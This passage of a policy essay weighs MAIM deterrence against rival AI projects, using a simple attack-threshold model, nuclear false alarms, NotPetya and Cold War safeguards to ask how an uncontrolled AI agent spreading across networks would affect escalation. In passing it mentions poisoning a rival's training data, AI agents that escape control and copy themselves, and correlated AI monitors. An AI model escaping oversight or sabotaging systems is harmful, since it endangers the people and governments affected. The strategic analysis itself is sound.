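According to the paper, deterrence should hold because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and be hard to cool and expand. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. A state's leaders will realise this, so they won't start a project that they expect to lose. The paper argues that this is already the situation between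 the AI powers and that no treaty is needed to create it. The hoped-for result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence until governments can agree to develop it slowly and under joint supervision.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, in response to a rival's research, and has to decide for itself when that research has become dangerous enough.

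### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple model shows what B's leaders have to weigh. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. B attacks if:

*q* × *s* × *D* > *C* + *r* × *W*

Here *q* is B's estimate of the probability that A's project escapes control, *s* is the share of that risk an attack would remove, and *D* is the damage to B from an escape. *C* is the cost of the attack itself, *r* is the chance that the attack leads to war, and *W* is B's loss from that war.

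Suppose *s* = 0.5, *D* = 1000, *C* = 2, *r* = 0.05 and *W* = 100. The attack then causes an expected loss of 2 + 5 = 7 and prevents an expected loss of 500 × *q*. B attacks if *q* is above 7/500, or 1.4 per cent.

If B's analysts put the chance of an escape at 1 per cent, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 5, and B holds back. If they put it at 2 per cent, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 10, and B attacks. No intelligence service can tell a 1 per cent chance of something unprecedented from a 2 per cent chance, so one alarming report or a new adviser could decide whether B attacks.

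The threshold is also very sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change | B attacks if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| The chance of war is 20 per cent | 4.4% |
| The attack removes a tenth of the risk | 7% |
| War is as costly as an escape | 10.4% |

The last row matters most for nuclear powers. The threshold in the original example is low largely because of the assumption that an escape would be ten times as bad as a war, which is hard to defend if the war is between the United States and China.

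An attack could also make an escape more likely. Suppose it wrecks A's main data centre and removes half the risk, but A then rebuilds in secret and skips safety tests to make up lost time. If the rush adds back four-fifths of the risk that the attack removed, *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 7 per cent. If the rush adds back more than the attack removed, *s* is negative, and the attack makes B less safe however much B feared an escape beforehand. Covert sabotage might raise the risk more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning a rival's training data or corrupting its model, and the hidden damage could make the system harder for A to control.

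The model leaves out the option of waiting. If B can learn more next month at little risk, it may do better to wait even when *q* is above the threshold. B's leaders will be much more tempted to act if they believe a recursion is about to start, since they may not get another chance.

Deterrence is supposed to stop A from reaching this point. If A's leaders know B's threshold, they can keep the project well below it. But B acts on its own estimate of *q*, which A can't observe. A might run a careful project and still be attacked because B's analysts overestimated the risk.

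### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

RAND published a reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), within days of the paper's first release. Mueller discussed several of the difficulties in his chapter later that year.

Governments would have to argue about when an AI project has become intolerable, whereas nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for ordinary research. The ladder ranks B's possible responses but doesn't specify which of A's actions would provoke each one. If B set a limit on the size of training runs, for instance, it would miss progress from better algorithms. Mueller says a precise red line makes a threat more credible but also lets a rival safely go right up to it. Leaders dislike committing themselves in advance, and in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out threats of this kind.

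Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the threat needs to be clear. They want governments to spell out the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a wider war. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. Their paper lists the task of defining the thresholds among its "wicked" problems, which have no final technical solution. A government that adopted MAIM now would be making threats before anyone had agreed on what would trigger them.

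B also has to know how far A has got. Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities as they would planes or missiles, and that existing capability tests are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about the balance of power.

Two other contributors to the collection disagree about how the speed of the race affects this problem. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security. In the model's terms, a faster race shortens the time B spends guessing at *q* but raises the actual chance of an escape. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which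 competitors have little reason to offer.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply much of the information that states lack about rivals' AI projects. They claim that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let spies into most AI companies. They also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that AI inspectors might later examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits, without revealing trade secrets.

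Spying has its own risks, because A may mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker. But if the sabotage is so quiet that A's engineers put the damage down to a software bug, A's government learns nothing about B's resolve and has no reason to slow down. A might also blame B for a real bug. To deter A, sabotage has to be recognisable, which makes retaliation more likely.

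### Dispersed computing and retaliation

An attack achieves more when more of the project is in one place. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large and has many duplicate facilities, so crippling it by physical means would take more than a few strikes with low casualties. A country might lose one data centre and move the work to another. Researchers' knowledge and copies of the model would also survive.

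*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that frontier AI still depends on large, concentrated data centres, which are visible from space and impossible to hide. It suggests relying on inspections later, when development needs less computing power or can be spread out. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If that happens, B would have to find and disable a great many sites, and *s* would be small for any attack short of a war.

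Covert operations have a similar weakness. Suppose B loses only 1 by carrying one out, and the operation has a 1 per cent chance of starting the same war. B's expected loss is 2, compared with 7 for the larger attack. But if the operation only delays the project and removes 5 per cent of the risk, it is worth doing only if B thinks the chance of an escape is above 4 per cent. Mueller makes the general point that attacks small enough to conceal may not achieve much. They may also be the hardest to deter, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden doesn't fear retaliation.

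If A, the leading state, identifies B as the attacker, its obvious response is to damage B's AI industry in return. That prospect may not deter B. Mueller, citing the RAND reply, observes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own industry in order to do greater damage to the leader's. A threat of mutual sabotage can therefore discourage the leader from racing while encouraging the state behind it to attack.

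To deter B, A would have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on B's military or economy. A's nuclear weapons probably discourage a large attack, but few people would believe a threat to use them over a ruined training run. The more credible A makes its threats of retaliation, the less credible B's threat of sabotage becomes, and MAIM depends on B's threat being credible.

The disagreement affects where to build data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote places so that an attack doesn't endanger cities. Mueller mentions building near civilians as a way to strengthen deterrence, since an attack there looks more likely to escalate. In the model, remote sites make an attack less likely to lead to war and make any war less destructive, which is good if an attack comes but also makes a rival more willing to launch one. Putting a likely military target next to a city to protect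 the target is a grim policy, and a remote site seems clearly better if there is any serious chance that deterrence will fail.

Leaders may never make these calculations. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency would leave governments badly prepared for a real loss of control, but it makes preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, particularly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

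### Fear of lost control and fear of a rival's success

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state might launch the same attack on a rival's AI project because the rival could lose control of its AI or because the rival could succeed. These reasons call for different remedies, so a planner needs to know which one is driving the other government.

If an AI system escaped state A's control, it would hurt A as well as its rival B. The two governments therefore have a common interest in preventing an escape, and B might even want to help A's engineers make the system safe. If B instead fears that A will succeed and then dominate it, better engineering in A would not reassure B.

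The model can include both fears. Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that A keeps control and uses the system to dominate B, and suppose that B would lose 1000 in this case too. An attack halves each risk, and B's expected loss from attacking is still 7. If *q* and *p* are both 1 per cent, an attack prevents an expected loss of 5 from each risk. Neither alone would justify an attack, but the total is 10, so B attacks. Now suppose A shows B truthful and convincing evidence that its controls work. B lowers *q* to 0.5 per cent but raises *p* to 1.5 per cent, because a system that obeys A is a better weapon. The preventable loss is still 10, so B still attacks.

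Notifying B of a safety problem would address only B's fear that A will lose control of the system. To reassure B completely, A would also have to limit what it could do with the system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes preventive war as particularly plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

Several arguments against preventive attack also apply to only one of the fears. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI won't end nuclear deterrence. A country planning to destroy all of another's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan in reality, and the defender could use decoys or move its launchers at random. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop bombs smuggled in or delivered by undersea drones. So a state with AGI would gain only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival.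 According to an essay on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and AI capabilities will probably spread even faster.

If Fearon and the Lawfare essay are right, B has much less to fear from A's success. But an uncontrolled system would be no less dangerous, and if the technology spread rapidly, more developers could lose control of one. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might see no need to attack because they doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private company. Such doubts may ease fears of American domination, but they are little reassurance that anyone will control the system.

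In the "Two Moonshots" scenario exercise run by Smith and colleagues, participants considered how the United States should respond to the prospect of China reaching AGI first. Their views on the size and nature of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI development but destabilise a crisis. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. Because these American players were worried about losing a race, the exercise offers little evidence about how a government would respond if it mainly feared that the winner would lose control of its AI.

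B's choice of attack also depends on what it fears. If B fears A's success, stealing A's model weights makes sense because it could help B catch up. But the theft would not prevent A from losing control of its AI, and it would create a second copy that someone else could lose control of. Destroying a data centre could address either fear, but only if it happens before the AI escapes.

Deterrence also requires someone to threaten. B can threaten A's government, but that government may not be able to restrain the company, and once a system is acting on its own, there may be nobody to threaten. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues apply Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to the danger of losing control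 of a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems. For an agent released by an individual, they rely instead on keeping dangerous models and chips from people who would misuse them.

### Riding out the race, or not running it

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever military capabilities a rival gets from AI. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

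In the model, a resilient industry lowers *s* because attacking it achieves less. Good countermeasures reduce the harm that a rival's success would do to the United States, which gives Washington less reason to attack first. Another paper from RAND argues that even modest advantages in resilience could allow a country that loses the race to advanced AI to pull ahead later. A government that believed this would be less desperate to come first.

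MAIM and AGI Rideout conflict over whether AI projects should be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Frelinger and Mueller want an industry that can survive an attack. The 1972 agreement worked because each side remained able to destroy the other. An attack is much less certain to stop a modern AI project, and Mueller doubts that the scattered, privately owned American industry could easily be made vulnerable enough to reassure anyone.

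Resilience has a drawback if B mainly fears an escape. B can't stop a reckless project that is hard to sabotage, so it may decide to strike before A's defences are finished. B may best apply the Rideout idea to lost control by protecting itself. If better-defended networks and working backups halved the damage from an escape, the threshold in the original example would double to 2.8 per cent. Such preparations threaten nobody, and they would also help if the escaped system came from a third country or from B's own laboratories. They would do much less against a superintelligence of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

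In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Restraint could reduce *q*, which resilience does not change.

Anyone arguing for restraint has to answer the belief that racing is the only safe choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this belief as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They assign points that serve only to rank the outcomes. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

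Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because it understates the dangers of racing for the country that races. They list preventive war and losing control of a misaligned system among the catastrophic risks, and they question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. If these dangers make racing against a rival that holds back worse than mutual restraint, a country should hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same. They accept that racing may still be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, so the decision depends heavily on what each government believes about the other.

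Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that stand to gain from it. But Rendall and colleagues can judge China only by its public actions, and an anxious American analyst would be looking for a secret project.

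## What past accidents and false alarms did and did not cause

Governments have previously had to decide whether an accident was an attack, sometimes within minutes. None of the well-known nuclear false alarms led to war, and neither did India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan. How much this should reassure planners depends on what stopped each incident from escalating and whether it would also work with an AI agent that nobody controls.

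### A spy plane over Siberia

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 spy plane at midnight on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, to collect air samples near the North Pole. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over the Soviet Union's Chukotka Peninsula. Soviet fighters from two bases tried to shoot him down but failed. American commanders in Alaska sent up two nuclear-armed fighters to guide him home and intercept the Soviet planes.

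The journalist Michael Dobbs reconstructed the flight from records that the National Security Archive (2008), an American research organisation, published with his findings. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and the U-2, followed the chase by listening to Soviet air defence communications. It told the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, only after Maultsby had left Soviet airspace, more than an hour and a half after he had entered it. President Kennedy heard four minutes later, so he had no say in the most dangerous part of the flight. He thought his own side had blundered and joked that somebody always fails to get the word, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. A general recalled McNamara shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. This popular detail is doubtful because the two governments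 set up the hotline only after the crisis.

The next day Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, asked whether the flight was a provocation. He wrote that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, since everything was at combat readiness. He also brought up a U-2 that had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin that summer. The US government had blamed the weather and promised that it wouldn't happen again, and he had believed it. But he now reasoned that bad weather could carry a plane across the border only if someone had ordered it to fly nearby, so the Pentagon must have known.

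Kennedy (1962) replied within hours in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, explaining the navigational error, expressing regret and promising precautions. He wrote that the pilot had returned to his home base, but Maultsby had run out of fuel and glided to another airstrip. Kennedy also left out the nuclear-armed fighters. But by then Khrushchev had agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba, and neither leader wanted to reopen the crisis over a plane that had already left.

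### Missiles that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the exact fault. People usually say instead that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake.

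Defense Secretary Harold Brown reassured President Carter about the false alarm in a memo now declassified as part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). When NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, he wrote, officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. They concluded in under six minutes that the alarm was false. Fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, but Brown insisted that nobody had put any nuclear forces on alert.

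Other accounts contradict Brown's description of how calmly everyone behaved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. According to a later release by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. Brown was explaining a failure in his own department to the president, so his description deserves some suspicion.

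The date of the most famous false-alarm phone calls is uncertain. William Odom, a military assistant, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute from calling him when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, because screens that night showed 2,220 missiles, 2,020 of them land-based and 200 from submarines.

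The 1979 alarm also did some diplomatic damage. Sources told *The New York Times* that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials, which was misleading if Brzezinski did get his call that night. The story may have calmed American readers, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was most worried by press reports that nobody had informed America's leaders, and he complained secretly to Carter. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow declared the reply unsatisfactory.

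Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, goes through the June alarms minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD constantly sent other command centres a count of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the circuits worked. On 3 June a chip costing less than 50 cents began putting twos into the count. At 2.25 a.m. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. By 2.27 bomber crews had orders to start their engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but at 2.49 Pentagon officers raised the alarm to a higher level. The episode lasted 33 minutes. When the fault returned three days later, bomber crews started their engines again, even though officers already knew about the fault.

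Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee much. Officers had sensor data that showed no attack, but the checklists they followed did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. A Senate report on the alarms raised the concern that an enemy could cause the same confusion on purpose by feeding stray data into the system. An officer who had trained for that possibility would be quick to see an AI agent in the network as the start of an attack. NORAD did learn something, however. It had launched fighters in November 1979 but did not do so in June 1980.

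### Two alarms in Moscow

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had about 25 minutes before they would land, according to Cunliffe (2022). Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and neither telescopes nor radar confirmed the launches, so he judged the alarm false. Cunliffe writes that Petrov ignored a rule to report any suspected attack, but according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

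Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, but Podvig's description of Soviet procedures makes this doubtful. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Its leaders could respond to an alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Several command centres above Petrov would also have assessed the alarm. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, nevertheless believed that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

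Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are available, so he argues from how the system was supposed to work. His argument is still more specific than the claim that one man saved the world. It may apply less well today, because since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use when there is reliable data of a ballistic missile attack, though Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

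On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it resembled a submarine-launched American Trident missile, which could have reached Moscow in about 15 minutes. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the operators never received the message, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase". Officials soon recognised the mistake and stood down (Russia Matters, *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia*, 2020).

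Peter Pry, an American military adviser, believed that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a perceived threat. But in the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger at all. Relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good in 1995, which made a surprise attack hard to believe. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how Russia would react to the same radar picture during a confrontation.

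### A stray missile and a runaway cyberattack

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew for about seven minutes and crashed near Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but had little chance of finding out what India intended before it landed. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed wrong.

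Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day. India publicly accepted responsibility only on 11 March, when its defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it instead blamed departures from procedure and dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not grant. But a single unarmed missile made no sense as an attack, and no further launches followed.

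The NotPetya malware did far more damage than the missile. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself, making data on the computers it infected unusable, and soon hit companies far outside Ukraine, including some in Russia. Cargo stopped moving at several of the shipping company Maersk's port terminals. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, roughly seven times the threshold that Stix and colleagues use for bounded loss of control.

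Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain and the United States publicly did the same only in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. The United States imposed sanctions and later charged Russian officers, but no government responded with military force.

NotPetya was a deliberate attack, though the attackers may not have meant it to spread so far. It resembles an uncontrolled agent because nobody could call it back once it was spreading. But a capable agent might also choose new targets or change its methods when defenders responded, which NotPetya could not do.

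### Whether accidents cause wars

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to study American nuclear weapons. Perrow argued that some systems are so complicated that nobody can foresee how their parts will interact, and so tightly connected that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. He thought serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen eventually, even if the staff were careful. Extra safeguards can make things worse because they add parts that can fail. For example, the missile count behind the June 1980 alarms was included to check the circuits.

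Sagan also doubted that organisations learn enough from their accidents. According to the National Security Archive, he criticised defence officials for blaming a cheap chip or a person who used the wrong tape rather than the design of the command system. He thought the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out much worse if they had happened during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

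The historian Marc Trachtenberg is sceptical that accidents like these would lead to war. He argued that Europe's leaders in 1914 understood what mobilising their armies meant and chose to do it, although people often cite the First World War as the classic war that nobody wanted. Geoffrey Blainey also rejected the idea of accidental war in *The Causes of Wars* (1973). Evan Luard, who surveyed wars since 1400, could not identify one that had started by accident.

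Sagan could be right that accidents are inevitable even if Trachtenberg is right that they don't cause wars. Planners mainly need to know whether leaders would still have time to choose. Leaders had weeks in 1914, but Brzezinski had only minutes. Horowitz applies the same disagreement to AI. Adding AI to nuclear systems is inherently risky if luck prevented an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War, but the risk may be manageable if planning and training prevented it. The June 1980 record contains evidence for both explanations, since working sensors contradicted the false display but officers took half an hour to act fully on the sensor data.

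The sceptics' conclusion also depends on a strict definition of accidental war. Leaders have gone to war over events they misread. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and by the end of April the United States was at war with Spain. Later investigators disagreed about the cause, and a 1976 study for the US Navy concluded that it was probably a fire on board. In August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second attack by North Vietnamese boats, which almost certainly never happened. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress soon authorised wider use of force.

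Both wars had deeper causes, as Trachtenberg would expect. Washington was already in a bitter dispute with Spain over Cuba and involved in Vietnam. But an AI accident would also be most dangerous when such tensions already exist. If some of B's leaders already want to confront A, they may see little reason to wait for the engineers' report on an agent in B's port.

### What a record without nuclear war can prove

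Suppose each of the five nuclear incidents between 1962 and 1995 had the same independent probability *x* of leading to nuclear war. The chance of getting through all five is:

(1 − *x*)⁵

Suppose each of five incidents had the same independent chance of ending in disaster. The chance that all five would pass without one is about 95 per cent if the risk per incident was 1 per cent, and still about 59 per cent if it was 10 per cent. A world that had taken large risks would therefore quite often have the same clean record as a safe one.

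There is also a selection problem, because people can study the record only if enough of them survive. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which each incident has a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. About 590 get through all five incidents without one. If nuclear war wiped out everyone in the other 410, every historian still alive would find that no alarm had ever led to nuclear war. Historians in much safer worlds would find the same thing, so none of them could tell from a clean record which kind of world they lived in.

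The problem is less severe if a nuclear war would leave historians alive, as a limited one surely would. It also barely affects evidence about conventional wars. If accidents often caused those wars, Luard should have found examples. The details of each incident are useful too. A planner can learn more from knowing that officers checked a second sensor than from knowing that no war followed.

Secrecy also distorts the record. The public did not know about a brief false alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo about it in 2012. The Soviet record is even less complete. If many harmless alarms remain secret, the typical alarm was less dangerous than the famous ones suggest, but governments may also have hidden some of the worst.

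### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to military force

Evidence from cyber operations is closer to the case of an AI agent. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans considered attacks carried out by different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after an attack by other means, even when they thought the attacks were comparable in magnitude. They seemed to judge an attack by its method as well as the harm it did.

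This suggests that B's government might face less public pressure to bomb A if an AI agent shut down a port than if a missile hit one. But a survey cannot show how a cabinet would act on intelligence reports. American respondents may also differ from people in a weaker country with fewer ways to respond.

*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), by Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, explains why governments have usually been restrained in cyberspace. Gaining the access needed for a serious cyberattack on a particular target often takes months, so leaders can't count on having one ready in a crisis. The effects of an attack are also uncertain and usually limited. Governments tend to treat cyber operations as part of intelligence work, which they expect from each other, and secrecy lets both sides avoid a public confrontation.

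A cyberattack can even replace a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly carried out cyberattacks on Iranian targets instead. The confrontation did not turn into a war. States have not always shown this restraint. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

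Most of the Lonergans' evidence concerns operations that governments controlled. A government can choose a target it can attack without killing anyone, keep the operation secret or stop when it has made its point, but an uncontrolled agent might do none of these. AI could also shorten the months of preparation that have slowed cyberattacks. The limited effects of most cyberattacks are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do, although B might well remain reluctant to answer a cyberattack with bombs.

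### What would be different with an uncontrolled agent

Most of the accidents were single events that the side responsible could explain, and they ended without help from the other side. The table compares them with an uncontrolled AI agent.

| Incident | What happened | Who could explain it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, 1962 | One flight | Kennedy, the next day | The plane left |
| NORAD alarm, 1979 | One alarm | NORAD, though not fully | Sensors showed no launches |
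| Soviet alarm, 1983 | One night's alarm | The Soviet warning staff | No missiles arrived |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | One launch | Norway, in advance | The rocket fell to earth |
| Indian missile, 2022 | One launch | India, two days later | The missile crashed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | One release, many victims | Russia, which denied it | Victims rebuilt their systems |
| Uncontrolled agent | Possibly many intrusions | Possibly nobody at first | Finding and stopping every copy |

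An agent that keeps acting gives the other government repeated chances to make a mistake. If each of 50 disturbances had an independent 1 per cent chance of provoking a military response, the chance of at least one response would be about 40 per cent. Officers might get used to the disturbances, which would lower the risk, but in June 1980 bomber crews started their engines in response to a fault that their commanders already knew about. Repeated incidents also reduce trust. Khrushchev accepted one explanation that blamed bad weather, but after the next U-2 flight he decided that the Pentagon had known all along.

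Kennedy could explain Maultsby's flight because the Air Force knew whose plane it was and where it had been. If an AI agent causes the incident, A's government may have to say that it doesn't know what the agent is doing or whether it came from A. Even OpenAI took a week to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A government that suspects an attack will find "we don't know yet" evasive even when it is true, but a confident explanation that later proves wrong will do more harm.

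The missile in Pakistan had crashed before anyone could decide how to respond, so waiting did no further damage. But while an agent is still spreading, B may lose another hospital or power station each day it waits. A also can't make the promise Kennedy made. McNamara could cancel the air-sampling flights, but if A doesn't know where all the copies of an agent are, it can't guarantee that the agent will stop.

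NotPetya is the most reassuring precedent because governments tolerated huge losses and went months without publicly agreeing on who was responsible. But the malware did most of its damage within the first day or so, so officials spent those months investigating an attack that was largely over.

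## What safeguards governments built against unintended war

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow built safeguards against a war that neither wanted. Some kept each side's own officers from starting one. Others were confidence-building measures, agreed practices such as notification that let rivals interpret each other's actions more accurately. All of these safeguards rely on conditions that held for missiles and warships, but only some of those conditions hold for an uncontrolled AI agent.

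### Locks on the weapons

In 1960 members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found allied planes carrying American nuclear bombs, with a single American sentry standing guard. An ally or a disobedient officer might have used one without the president's order. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks built into the weapons that prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

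The two-person rule is a procedural safeguard against the same danger. It forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of a second centre normally has to agree as well, a safeguard that was missing at Malmstrom in 1962.

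If each of two launch officers had a one in 1,000 chance of turning the key without a valid order, and their errors were independent, the chance of both doing so would be one in a million. But if both officers trust the same false display, their errors are not independent, and the second key adds little protection. A company has the same problem if it requires two AI monitors to approve an agent's risky actions but runs both on the same model.

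Nobody is known to have launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, though it is impossible to say how much the locks helped prevent this. Armed forces also have a reason to weaken any control that might delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the Minuteman unlock code set to all zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denies this.

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon works because the lock stays with the weapon and nobody can copy the warhead. A developer can, and probably should, require two people to approve an AI agent's access to passwords or networks. But those approvals no longer restrict the agent once it is running a copy of itself on someone else's server.

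### A line between the leaders

Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had already proposed a direct link in disarmament talks at the United Nations. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two governments grew impatient and moved the subject into bilateral talks. They signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

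The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side sent written messages in its own language, which let translators work from a text and gave leaders time to think before answering.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was first put to serious use during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. The Soviet navy was watching the carriers and could have misread the movement, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to Syria.

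A hotline also requires someone willing to answer and a caller with useful information, as Johnson had about where his planes were going.

### A duty to report interference

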